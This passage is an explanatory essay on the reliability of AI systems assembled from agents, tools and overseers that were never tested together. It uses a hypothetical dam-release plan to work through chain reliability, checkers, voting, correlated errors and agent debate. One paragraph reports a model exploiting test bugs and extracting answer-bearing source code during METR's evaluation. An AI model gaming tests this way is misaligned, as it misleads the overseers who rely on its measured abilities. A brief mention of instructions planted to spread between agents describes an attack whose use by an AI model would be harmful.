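# Reliability of AI systems assembled from agents, tools and overseers that have never worked together

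## What an assembled system is, and what one attempt means

An assembled system is a set of AI agents, software tools and people that someone combines for one task, although nobody has trained or tested them together. The agents may come from different companies, and the people may be new to the software. Each part can be good at its own job while the reliability of the combination remains unknown. Reliability is the probability that a system does its task correctly, under stated conditions and within the stated time.

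Such combinations have become easier to put together because companies now sell agents as a service, so an organisation can buy one without being able to build one. This change is described in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report that the Gradient Institute, an Australian research institute, prepared for the Australian government. Assembled systems still seem to be uncommon, though. The institute consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups, and found that, as of mid-2026, few organisations deliberately connect their agents. Where customer-facing systems do chain agents, one agent usually passes its whole context to the next, which leaves little room for misunderstanding. These findings come from selected industry contacts, not a survey, and public data on agent failures are scarce, according to the report. Most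 evidence about assembled systems therefore probably has to come from experiments.

### A dam release in six hours

In a hypothetical case, heavy rain has filled a reservoir, and a river authority has six hours to plan an emergency release of water. The work has five stages: reading the gauge data, forecasting the flow, setting the release schedule, planning evacuation routes, and drafting the orders. The forecasting and routing agents come from different suppliers. A checking agent reviews the outputs, and a duty officer approves them. All of these worked separately yesterday, but nobody has ever run the five stages as a chain.

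*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example, also invented, from manufacturing. A forecasting agent that handles difficult market data well misreads 10,500 units on a bar chart as 105,000. The procurement agent then places rush orders for the larger number. The error gets through because the procurement agent does its own job correctly on the figure it received. The example illustrates a cascading reliability failure, one of six failure modes on the institute's list. If the river forecast were wrong by the same factor of ten, the schedule, routes and orders could all be wrong even though they were consistent with one another.

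### The parts

A language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word or part of a word. Models that do this well can also interpret instructions and work through problems in several steps.

An agent is a language model that runs in a loop, choosing an action, receiving the result and choosing again. In a workflow, by contrast, a programmer fixes the sequence of steps beforehand. If a river gauge fails, the forecasting agent can look for rainfall data elsewhere and run its forecast again, while a workflow would do only what its programmer specified for that case, which may be nothing. An agent's flexibility makes it attractive in an emergency, but usually also makes it somewhat less predictable.

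The software around the model is the harness. It gives the model instructions, memory, tools and messages, and turns the model's outputs into actions. Some writers, including those at the Gradient Institute, reserve "harness" for the software that runs the loop and call the added tools and memory a "scaffold". Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses the two words interchangeably in an engineering post on evaluation, and points out that anyone who evaluates "an agent" is evaluating the harness and the model together. So if the routing supplier tested its model in its own harness and the river authority runs the model in a different one, the authority has test results for a different agent from the one it is using.

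A tool is a program that an agent can call, such as the gauge database, a flood simulation or a road map service. The orchestrator is the agent or program that divides the task, assigns the pieces and collects the results. The agents that receive the pieces generally cannot see the whole task, so when the orchestrator divides it badly, all of their work is worse. An overseer is a person who can approve, correct or stop what the system does, such as the duty officer in the dam case. The checking agent is another component, not an overseer, and it may make the same mistakes as the agents whose work it checks.

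Agents and tools exchange messages under a communication protocol, a set of rules for the messages' form and order. The two protocols that matter most here are the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools and data, and Agent2Agent (A2A), which connects agents to other agents. Under A2A, an agent publishes a card that describes what it can do and how to reach it, and other agents read the card and send that agent work. Before A2A, engineers had to write custom code for each pairing of agents from different frameworks, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026). The first stable version of A2A appeared in March 2026.

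It is less clear how much meaning the protocol carries. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) credits A2A with "a common semantic model", but it also quotes Luca Muscariello, a Cisco engineer, who calls it a "syntactic layer" and hopes for richer semantics to come. Muscariello's description fits the dam example better, because a message can be correctly formatted and still leave open whether "peak flow" means the flow at the dam wall or at the bridge in town. Reid and colleagues have the same reservation about message formats in general, because two organisations can fill in the same field and mean different things by it.

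### What "untrained" can mean

Someone who calls such a system untrained may mean that its parts never trained together, that nobody tested them together, or that they have had no training on the task at hand. Any one of these can be true without the others.

Developers can train agents as a team. *Improving LLM Collaboration via Multi-Agent Preference Learning* (2026), for example, applies preference-based training to groups of language-model agents, with and without a central coordinator. This training steers models towards the outputs that a judge prefers. Agents trained together have a chance to adapt to their partners, which the forecasting and routing agents in the dam case have not had. Those agents may be even less prepared to work together because developers train most language models to deal with a single user. The Gradient Institute counts this as a risk factor wherever an agent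 must deal with several counterparts at once.

A combination can pass a joint test without any joint training, but the number of possible combinations makes it hard to test them all. With ten candidate agents for each of five roles, there are 100,000 possible teams. *Learnware and AI Model Management System* (2026) therefore treats profiling every combination as infeasible. It proposes instead that each agent's developer write a machine-readable specification of what the agent can do and which tools, messages and interactions others can use to combine with it. A complete theory of such specifications for general agents is still an open problem, according to the paper.

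The river authority needs only one team out of the 100,000, and could test that one if it knew early enough which it would need. But the result would go out of date. In their 2025 report, Reid and colleagues advise re-testing any agent after a software update, because a new model version can change how the whole system behaves. A combination that passed its tests in spring may be untested by autumn, even if all its components have the same names.

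A system is assembled if its parts have not been trained or tested together, whatever their experience of the task. The forecasting agent may have learned from decades of data on this very river, or it may have no experience with reservoirs. Even an agent with excellent experience of the task may never have worked with its partners. A team with long practice together can also face a task that is new to all of its members.

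None of this implies that the parts are weak. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) gave 32 language models small mazes to solve, first alone with the full map and then in pairs in which each partner saw only part of it. Half of the models came close to a perfect score alone, but nearly all of them did worse in a pair, even though the partner was a copy of the same model. Newer models may well handle these mazes better, but the result shows that skill at a task is separate from skill at sharing it, so a supplier who tests a model alone has not measured how well it works with a partner.

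Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026), in its summary of *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, states as a premise that a system of individually safe and reliable agents "is not necessarily a safe and reliable system". This means that such a system can be unsafe or unreliable, but not how often that happens, which presumably varies a good deal from task to task.

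### Systems that look similar

A company's product can contain many agents without being an assembled system. Anthropic's Research system has a lead agent that delegates to specialised subagents, which work in parallel. One company designed those parts to fit, decides when to change them, and can run the whole system repeatedly on different questions. Failures over a few thousand runs are therefore decent evidence about the next run, if the next question resembles the earlier ones. The Gradient Institute's 2025 report mostly concerns systems of this sort, since it assumes agents "designed to coexist and interact". We cannot assume that of the agents in an assembled system. The report does include one setting that comes close to an assembled system, in which departments of one organisation each deploy their own agents, which then have to discover one another.

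A failure rate from ordinary use is a poor guide to how a system will perform under attack, because an attacker searches for the weakest point and returns to it. An attacker may plant instructions that spread from agent to agent, or exploit two agents' different readings of the same field. The same weakness can also cause an accident. In the dam case, everyone wants the plan to work, but the parts can still fail to work together.

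### High stakes and single attempts

A task is high-stakes if failure would cause a large or irreversible loss. A task is a single attempt if people will carry it out once and cannot retry it after a failure. A task can easily be one without the other, though writers on AI risk often have both in mind at once.

A passenger flight from Sydney to Singapore is high-stakes, since a crash would be a catastrophe, but each flight follows a long record of similar flights. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources uses the route as an example of cooperation that has become routine, in which two national regulators and two air traffic control systems work across the border under a shared framework. By contrast, suppose someone puts a few agents together to run the slides and subtitles at a colleague's retirement party. The party happens only once, but nonsensical subtitles would do little harm.

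The dam release is high-stakes and a single attempt, though steps within it can be repeated. During the six hours, the forecasting agent can run its model again, the checking agent can send a draft back, and the harness can restore a saved state after a bad step. None of this helps once the gates are open. "Single attempt" therefore describes the outcome, and the attempt becomes final when no one can take the action back any longer.

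That moment may come earlier than the duty officer expects. Reid and colleagues describe "cross-boundary irreversibility". Once an organisation has committed to an action or sent data across an organisational boundary, it cannot reverse this alone, and any remedy can proceed only as fast as people or legal processes allow. If an agent sends the evacuation order to a neighbouring district's system, the authority may be unable to recall it, even though no water has moved yet.

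The usual description of reliability is also hard to apply to a single attempt. The Gradient Institute describes reliability as the ability to succeed consistently across repeated trials. The dam release has no repeated trials, which limits what anyone can infer about it beforehand.

### Who governs the parts

It also matters whether one organisation controls all the components. The Gradient Institute sorts systems of agents into three tiers by the minimum governance shared by any two interacting agents. The last column applies the tiers to the dam.

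| Tier | What binds the agents | Basis of trust | A version of the dam system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organisation deploys every agent and sets the rules | Direct knowledge of where each agent comes from | The authority licenses both suppliers' agents, sets their permissions and can stop them |
| Federated governance | Several organisations govern their own agents under a shared agreement and on shared infrastructure | The framework vouches for the participants | A road agency runs the routing agent under a standing emergency agreement |
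| Open environment | No central body; at most, voluntary standards | Verification, or no trust at all | The forecasting agent takes rainfall estimates from an unknown agent on the public internet |

An authority that buys from two suppliers can still be under singular governance. When a vendor runs an agent on a customer's behalf, Reid and colleagues treat the two as jointly deploying one agent. This changes if a supplier puts its own agent at the far end of the connection, for example to answer the routing agent's questions about closed roads. The system then contains an agent that the authority does not govern, and the authority may not know this.

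The tiers describe who can act when something goes wrong, not whether the parts have ever worked together. Even an authority with complete control over its agents has an assembled system if it connected them only this morning. The tier does affect how likely the parts are to be tested together beforehand. Under singular governance, the authority can order a joint test if the six hours allow it. Under federated governance, a joint test needs the other organisation's cooperation, either voluntary or written into the agreement, because neither side can see much of the other's agent. In an open environment, the authority may not know which agent it will be dealing with until the first message arrives, when the plan is already under way.

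## From the reliability of parts to the reliability of the whole

Each supplier in the dam case can report how often its own agent succeeds. The river authority needs to know how often the whole chain succeeds, and because nobody has run the chain, it has to work this out from the suppliers' figures. The arithmetic is easy, but the answer depends on whether the components tend to fail on the same occasions, which separate tests of each component cannot show.

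### Capability and reliability

Capability is what an agent can do. Developers usually measure it by accuracy, the share of tasks in a standard test set (a benchmark) that the agent gets right in one run. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that accuracy leaves out much of what matters once people depend on an agent. For example, two agents can be equally accurate even if one always fails on the same kind of task and the other fails at random, or if one misplaces files and the other deletes them.

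The Princeton team took four dimensions of reliability from aviation, nuclear power and similar fields. It tested 15 models, released by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that need web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, and the team used only the 26 tasks that other researchers had verified. Each agent tried every task five times.

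| Dimension | Question | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent do the same thing when it repeats a task? | Compare outcomes, actions and costs over five runs | Outcomes varied in all models; small models were often as consistent as large ones, or more so |
| Robustness | Does it keep working when conditions change a little? | Inject tool faults, change data formats, reword the instructions | Most models coped with faults and new formats; many did worse after rewording |
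| Predictability | Does its confidence match its results? | Ask the agent afterwards how confident it is | Average confidence has become more accurate; telling successes from failures has improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA |
| Safety | How much harm do its failures do? | A language model looks for broken rules and rates the severity | Newer models break fewer rules; wrong charges and refunds are the most common violation |

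Accuracy rose substantially over those 24 months, but the overall reliability score, which averages the first three dimensions, rose only a little. It improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of the average because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would still get a good mean score.

This score measures how consistent an agent is, not how likely it is to do its task correctly, so an agent that fails every time gets a perfect score. On Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the agent with the lowest accuracy, 16.7%, has an outcome consistency of 0.80, while another with 71.1% accuracy has 0.71. The river authority would need both accuracy and consistency figures for the right kind of task, since Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists an overall consistency of 0.61 on one benchmark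 and 0.84 on the other.

The team used one harness per benchmark, and a different harness might give a different profile. An early version of the consistency formula wrongly gave zero to every task with mixed results, and some agents had been able to find GAIA's answers online. The general trend remained after the team corrected both problems.

The result about rewording probably matters most for an assembled system. A supplier writes its own test instructions, but in the dam case the orchestrator writes the forecasting agent's instructions. If the supplier always asked for "maximum flow" and the orchestrator asks for "peak discharge", the supplier's reliability figure may already be too high.

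A reliability figure also depends on what counts as a failure. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, count a system as behaving reliably when it recognises that it lacks the information to answer and hands over to a person. A forecasting agent that reports a dead gauge and stops has therefore not failed by their definition, although the authority still has no forecast. The calculations below ignore such handovers and treat every output as right or wrong.

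### At least once, or every time

Developers summarise repeated runs in two ways. The measure pass@k is the probability that an agent succeeds at least once in k runs, and pass^k is the probability that it succeeds in all k. If every run succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ  and  pass^k = pᵏ.

An agent with a 60% chance of success on each of five independent runs has a 99.0% chance of succeeding at least once (pass@5) and a 7.8% chance of succeeding every time (pass^5). A company could advertise its pass@5 score even though its customers' experience would be closer to pass^5.

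An agent that always solves the same 60% of tasks and never solves the rest has an accuracy, pass@5 and pass^5 of 60%. Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency by averaging (2p − 1)² over the tasks, where p is the agent's chance of solving a task. This agent scores 1, while an agent with a 60% chance on every task, and so the same accuracy, scores 0.04.

Real agents seem to fall between these extremes. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports GPT-5's results on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of these tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

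For a single attempt, k is 1 and both measures reduce to p. A high pass@5 helps the river authority only if someone can recognise the right answer among five drafts before the gates open. Consistency still matters because it affects how well a rehearsal predicts the real attempt. One trial on a close copy of the real task is very informative if the agent's success depends almost entirely on the task, but a good trial is only weak evidence that the next will go well if the agent's results vary at random.

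### Shorter tasks for a higher success rate

METR's time horizons, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), show how much shorter tasks must be for an agent to succeed at them more often. METR times human experts on a set of tasks, runs the agent on the same tasks, and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The 50% and 80% horizons are the task lengths at which that chance is 50% and 80%. Both refer to the time a person would need, and agents are usually several times faster when they succeed.

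In METR's original estimates from March 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, about a quarter as long. METR's first estimates for Claude Opus 4.5, in December 2025, were a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, less than a tenth as long. Both models are now old, and METR has since changed its task suite, but the comparison shows that a large gain at 50% can come with a much smaller one at 80%.

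Neither level is anywhere near what a dam release needs. The fitted curve has the form

success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ),

where t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet b is about 1, which would put the 99% horizon at one ninety-ninth of the 50% horizon, or 36 seconds. The same calculation for Claude Opus 4.5 gives about 7 seconds. It is hard to believe that the newer model was so much worse at short tasks, so the curve probably cannot bear this extrapolation. METR does not publish a 99% horizon. It would need many more very short tasks to measure one, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. It does expect horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend over time.

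The tasks also limit what anyone can conclude. Most come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and are self-contained and easy to score automatically. METR finds that agents do worse on messier work. METR (2026) also finds that few tasks in the suite are still too hard for the latest models, and it treats estimates above 16 hours as unreliable. Some models also cheat. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, the model exploited bugs in the tests and in one case extracted source code that contained the expected answer, so the estimate depended heavily on how METR counted those runs. In the title of a later METR post, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

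Figures from real work are lower than the benchmarks might suggest. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. In March the figures were 23% and 13%. Success rates varied by type of task, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that serves models to users. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam takes data of this kind as evidence that METR's time horizons greatly overstate what agents can do in practice. He may be right that the horizons are too high, but the rise since March is harder to interpret, because OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they give to agents as the models improved.

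METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes longer horizons mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, while Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton find little gain in reliability. I think these findings seem to conflict because the two groups are measuring different things. An agent that makes fewer mistakes per step, or repairs more of them, can finish longer tasks, but its results can still vary from run to run on tasks near the limit of its ability.

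### A chain of five stages

The dam plan is also a series of steps, with a different component at each. Let r₁ be the probability that the first stage gives a correct output, r₂ the probability that the second does so when the first was correct, and so on. The probability that all five are correct is the product

R = r₁ × r₂ × r₃ × r₄ × r₅.

If each of the five stages succeeds 97% of the time, the reliability of the whole chain, R, is 0.97⁵, or 85.9%, so the chain fails on about one task in seven.

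This figure depends on three assumptions. The first is that any error at any stage spoils the final plan, so no later stage corrects it and no error is too small to matter. The second is that each stage performs as well on the previous stage's correct output as it did on the supplier's test inputs. The third is that handovers never garble a correct output. If each of the four handovers between stages has a 1% chance of doing so, the figure drops to 82.5%.

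The product rule holds without independence if each r is the stage's success rate given that the earlier stages were right. But suppliers test their agents separately, so the authority knows only each agent's overall success rate. If the failures never overlap, the chain succeeds 85% of the time. If all five agents always fail on the same occasions, it succeeds 97% of the time, because one failure is enough to break the chain. Shared errors thus make a plain chain somewhat more reliable than the product suggests. Pan and colleagues rightly warn that agents built on the same model often fail together, which makes it invalid to multiply their reliabilities. Doing so errs on the side of caution for a chain in which every stage must succeed, but it dangerously overestimates the reliability of checkers and voters.

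A long chain needs very reliable steps. For a five-stage chain to succeed 99% of the time, each stage must succeed about 99.8% of the time. *The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) calculates that if each step succeeds 99% of the time, a chain of 100 steps succeeds 36.6% of the time and a chain of 1,000 steps almost never does. These figures assume that nobody notices mistakes before the chain ends, but agents do sometimes notice their own and repair them.

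### Adding a checker

Suppose the checking agent reviews the output of every stage and catches 80% of the errors, and the stage then repairs every error caught. The error rate per stage falls from 3% to 0.6%. The chain then succeeds 0.994⁵, or 97.0%, of the time, which eliminates about four fifths of the failures that occurred without the checker.

That assumes the checker is equally likely to catch any error, whatever its cause. If the checking agent runs on the same model as the forecasting agent, or reads the same faulty gauge, some errors will look right to both. If half of all errors are of this kind and the checker catches none of them, it still catches 80% of the other half, or 40% of the total. Each stage then has an error rate of 1.8%, and the chain succeeds 91.3% of the time.

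In general, if e is the error rate of a stage, c the share of unshared errors that the checker catches, s the share of errors that it shares, and n the number of stages, then

R = [1 − e(1 − c(1 − s))]ⁿ.

The formula can help the authority decide what to improve. Making the checker perfect while it still shares half of the errors raises the chain's reliability to 92.7%. Leaving the checker at 80% but cutting the shared errors from a half to a quarter raises it to 94.1%. A checker that shares fewer errors can therefore improve reliability more than a better checker can, although a supplier is more likely to have a figure for c than for s.

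These results leave out false alarms. Suppose the checker that shares no errors also rejects 5% of correct outputs, and one in ten of the resulting revisions introduces a mistake. The chain's reliability then drops from 97.0% to about 94.7%. Each alarm also uses up some of the six hours. The duty officer is a different kind of checker, whose attention and knowledge need separate treatment.

### Three agents and a vote

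Another option is to have three agents do the same job and take the answer that at least two of them give. With an error rate of p for each agent and independent errors, two particular agents fail while the third succeeds with probability p²(1 − p). There are three such pairs, and all three agents fail with probability p³. The vote therefore fails with probability

3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³.

When p is 10%, this is 2.8%. The calculation is slightly pessimistic because it assumes that agents that are wrong all give the same wrong answer. If two forecasting agents give different wrong numbers, the vote has no winner, and the authority at least knows that something is wrong.

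Now suppose that a fifth of each agent's error rate comes from a common cause, such as a misreported gauge, that makes all three wrong together. The common cause occurs 2% of the time, and each agent has a further 8% chance of failing independently. The vote fails with probability 0.02 + 0.98 × (3 × 0.08² − 2 × 0.08³), which is about 3.8%.

Adding more voters does little to reduce failures from the common cause. With five agents, the vote fails 0.9% of the time if errors are fully independent and 2.4% of the time with the common cause. Even a thousand agents could not bring the latter rate below 2%.

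The same method works for the dam chain. If three agents vote at every stage, each with an error rate of 3%, the chain succeeds 98.7% of the time when errors are independent and 96.2% when a fifth of errors have a common cause. The second figure is lower than the one for a single checker that shared no errors, even though voting triples the number of agents.

### Independent errors, from relays to language models

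The idea of building a reliable machine from unreliable parts goes back to John von Neumann's *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1956). He proposed running parts of a computation several times and passing the results through components that output the majority value. Those components can fail too, and his scheme cannot control errors if they fail one time in six or more. He assumed that parts fail independently, which is sometimes reasonable for relays and vacuum tubes that wear out at random.

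Software fails because of bugs rather than wear, and every copy of a program has the same bugs. Engineers therefore hoped that separate teams, working from the same specification, would make different mistakes. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). They had students at two universities write 27 versions of a missile-defence program, then ran all of them on a million random inputs. Most versions were very reliable alone, and six never failed. But at least two versions failed on the same input 1,255 times, far more often than if their failures had been independent. Although the programmers had worked separately, they made mistakes in the same difficult parts of the problem.

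Variation in task difficulty can produce such a pattern even when agents share no training or code, as Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had shown mathematically in 1985. Suppose that agents have a 2% error rate on easy tasks and 18% on hard ones, with equal numbers of each. Their average error rate is 10%, and on any given task they fail independently. Two-out-of-three voting still fails 4.3% of the time, rather than the 2.8% expected if every task had a 10% error rate, because most of the errors fall on the hard tasks, where voting works less well. Hard tasks presumably include emergencies that occur only once in decades.

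Language models can make the same mistakes because they learn from overlapping data with similar methods, and several products may use the same underlying model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models and found that, on one benchmark, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Chance alone would give 33% if each question had three equally tempting wrong answers. The correlation was strongest among the largest and most accurate models, even when they came from different companies. The Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* concludes that unanimous agreement among agents can be a warning sign, particularly on an unfamiliar or ambiguous question.

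The 60% figure can't be put directly into the voting formula because it measures how often two models agree when both are wrong, and the formula also requires the rate at which both are wrong. Patel and colleagues report figures closer to this second quantity: a correlation between errors of 0.42 for repeated runs of one model, 0.18 when they increased the randomness of its outputs, and about 0.08 between models from different families. So diversity seems to help. But they used small models on simple business tasks, and the correlation could well be higher for strong models on a hard forecast.

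### Voting at every small step

The most optimistic answer to the product rule is to cut a task into tiny steps and vote on each one. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson et al., 2025) describes MAKER, a system that used this method to solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves, and MAKER made all of them correctly.

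Each call to the language model handled a single move. The model received the current position, the previous move and the strategy to follow. MAKER kept sampling answers until one was three votes ahead of any other, and it discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted, since these often indicate that the model has become confused. When there are only two candidate answers and samples are independent, the right one wins a race to a lead of k votes with probability

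1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ),

where p is now the chance that a sample is right. With p at 99.8% and a lead of three, a step goes wrong about eight times in a billion. Over a million steps the chance of any error is still under 1%. Without voting, the same model would make its first mistake after about 500 moves on average.

This is a real run with a checkable result, so it is strong evidence that voting can overcome random errors over a very long chain. There was apparently no position among the million where the model was more likely to choose a wrong move than the right one, since more votes would have made that error more certain. However, the researchers had supplied the strategy, and every position in the puzzle has the same simple structure. A flood plan has few steps of that kind, and someone still has to find the strategy.

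The Six Sigma Agent applies a similar idea to office work. Patel and colleagues at Lyzr, which sells agent software, use a planner to split jobs such as invoice checking into small actions. Five cheap models perform each action, and the software groups answers with similar meanings and chooses the answer from the largest group. If the vote is close, the system adds more agents, up to 13. The paper's main reported result is 3.4 errors per million actions, compared with 50,000 for one cheap model.

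The figure of 3.4 errors per million is doubtful. The paper's appendix derives the error rates from the voting formula, assuming independent errors, so they appear to be calculated rather than observed. But for 13 agents with a 5% error rate, the formula gives about 1.0 error per million. The figure of 3.4 is the target from the Six Sigma method of quality control, after which the system is named.

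The correlation of 0.08 is a bigger problem. Patel and colleagues' formula for correlated errors adds the correlation times the single-agent error rate to the error rate from independent errors. The added term is 0.08 × 5%, or 0.4%, which is 4,000 errors per million. With 13 agents, the system could tolerate a correlation of only about 0.00005 and still meet its target. Patel and colleagues claim it could tolerate about 0.99, but they seem to have solved their equation for the wrong quantity. The formula gives an upper bound, so the true error rate may be lower than 0.4%, but only a large count of real errors could establish that.

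The reported votes are also hard to reconcile with independent errors. If five agents each erred independently on 5% of actions, two or more would err together on 2.3% of actions. Patel and colleagues report that about 11% of votes were contested, and their example of a contested vote is a three-to-two split. Perhaps many of the actions had no clear right answer. In one case they made good use of disagreement, when a split over the severity of a security report prompted a human review.

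### Which tasks can be cut up

Patel and colleagues require that each small action cannot usefully be split further, that someone can objectively determine whether its output is correct, and that it has only one correct output. Reading a gauge fits well. If three agents read the same display, a misplaced decimal point in one reading will probably stand out.

The other stages of the dam plan fit less well. Nobody can check the flow forecast until the water arrives, and three forecasting agents that use the same rainfall data may agree on the same wrong number. A program can check parts of the release schedule, such as whether the gates can open fast enough, but there is no single right answer to how much flooding to accept upstream to reduce flooding downstream. An agent can verify that an evacuation route avoids every road listed as closed, but the list won't show that a farmer parked a truck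 across the bridge an hour ago. The drafted orders are easier to check, because a simple comparison can show whether their times and places match the schedule.

Even if every step can be checked, the division into steps may be wrong. If the planner leaves out the hospital by the river, each agent can still do its job correctly and every vote can be unanimous. The Six Sigma Agent has a single planner, and the later votes don't catch its mistakes.

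The mechanism that counts the votes can fail too, as von Neumann recognised. The Six Sigma Agent groups answers by comparing numerical representations of their meaning, so that "$5M" and "$5,000,000" count as the same answer. Two sentences that differ only in a number, such as 10,500 and 105,000, might also score as very similar. Comparing numbers exactly with an ordinary program is probably safer.

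### When agents see each other's answers

All the voting formulas assume that agents answer separately. Many systems instead let agents read one another's answers and revise their own, a method called multi-agent debate. This can help because another agent's answer may contain an argument or fact the first agent had missed. Patel and colleagues cite one system in which three models criticised each other's answers until they agreed, which raised the score on a set of very difficult science questions from 46.9% to 68.2%.

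But agents can also talk each other out of the right answer. Suppose three agents, each 90% accurate, answer a yes-or-no question, and two say yes while one says no. If their errors are independent, the odds are nine to one that the pair is right, so the third agent has good reason to switch. If the two are copies of one model and always make the same mistakes, they count as one opinion, and the odds are even. The third agent usually can't tell which case it is in. If it had the right answer and switches, the overseer sees a unanimous vote for the wrong answer instead of a disagreement.

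The order in which agents answer can have the same effect. If three agents each have a 10% error rate and two of them copy whoever answers first, their vote fails 10% of the time, no less often than a single agent. If the two copy half the time and answer independently otherwise, the vote fails 6.4% of the time, more than twice the 2.8% for independent answers.

Experiments with language models have found this sort of conformity. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025), Wynn, Satija and Hadfield found that debate sometimes lowered accuracy, and that models often switched from correct answers to incorrect ones after reading their peers' reasoning. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared debate with a plain majority vote on seven benchmarks and found that the vote alone accounted for most of the gains credited to debate. It also gives a mathematical model in which, without an outside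 source of correction, a round of debate leaves each agent's expected chance of being right unchanged, because some agents improve, others get worse, and the two effects cancel on average.

That model is idealised, and debate should do better when agents hold different information. If the forecasting agent knows the rainfall and the routing agent knows that a bridge has its own gauges, each can give the other new evidence. If both have read the same file, discussion adds no evidence, though it may still expose an error in reasoning. Pan and colleagues cite a related mathematical result, that a chain of agents with no new outside information cannot outperform an ideal decision-maker with all the agents' information.

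An easy precaution is to record every agent's answer before any agent can see the others'. After the agents discuss the question, the duty officer can compare their final vote with the first one. If a 2–1 split in favour of a small release has become a 3–0 vote for a large one, she can ask what new fact led the two agents to change their answers.

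## Coordinating with an unfamiliar partner

Voters and debaters do the same job and compare answers, but in most of the dam plan the agents do different jobs, and the right choice for one depends on what another chooses. For example, if the forecasting agent enters a zero for any gauge it distrusts, the routing agent must read zero as "unknown" and not as "dry". Such a choice is a convention. Many conventions are arbitrary, because a different one would have worked just as well, so two capable agents can each choose sensibly and still fail together.

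### Ad hoc teamwork and zero-shot coordination

Michael Bowling and Peter McCracken studied the problem in *Coordination and Adaptation in Impromptu Teams* (2005), using simulated robot footballers that had to join a team they had never practised with. Peter Stone and colleagues named the problem ad hoc teamwork in 2010. A designer controls one agent but not its teammates, and the agent can watch them and adapt during the task.

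Hengyuan Hu and colleagues defined zero-shot coordination in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020). It is stricter in that the agents first meet in the test, with no practice in which to adjust to each other. It is more lenient in that their designers may agree beforehand on a general rule for building agents, as long as the rule doesn't mention the particular task. Hu and colleagues ask which rule designers should choose if they know their agents will have to work together but don't know the task.

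The two terms overlap. *CooT* (Wang, Chuang and colleagues, 2026) treats zero-shot coordination as one line of work within ad hoc teamwork. The dam case has features of both. The two suppliers could have followed the same industry guideline, and their agents have six hours to learn about each other. But the agents have to use anything they learn within those six hours, because there is no second release.

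### Self-play and cross-play

A self-play score is what an agent earns when its partner is a copy of itself. A cross-play score is what two independently made agents earn together. Since a task may have two different roles, the cross-play score averages both ways of assigning them:

cross-play(A, B) = ½ [S(A₁, B₂) + S(B₁, A₂)],

where S is the average score and A₁ is agent A in the first role. The self-play score of A is S(A₁, A₂).

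Training agents by self-play tends to produce arbitrary conventions. Hu and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which two players each pull one of ten levers without talking. If they pull the same lever, they score 1 point for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. An agent that trains with its own copy will probably settle on one of the nine. If it happens to pull the fourth lever slightly more often early in training, that lever earns slightly more on average, so both copies pull it more and end with a perfect self-play score of 1. Another agent, trained the same way from a different random start, might settle on the seventh lever. Pairs of agents trained separately like this match only one time in nine, for an average of 0.11 points.

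In the lever game, two players score only if they choose the same one of ten levers. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. People playing with a stranger usually choose the tenth because it is the only one that stands out. Other-Play, a training rule from Hu and colleagues, gets agents to do the same. During training, it randomly swaps the labels of interchangeable things between the two partners, so one agent's fourth lever may be the other's seventh. A habit that depends on the labels then scores 0.11 on average, while choosing the tenth lever scores 0.9. The rule requires designers to know which parts of a task are interchangeable, which is easy with levers, but nobody has such a list for a flood plan.

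### Training for partners unknown

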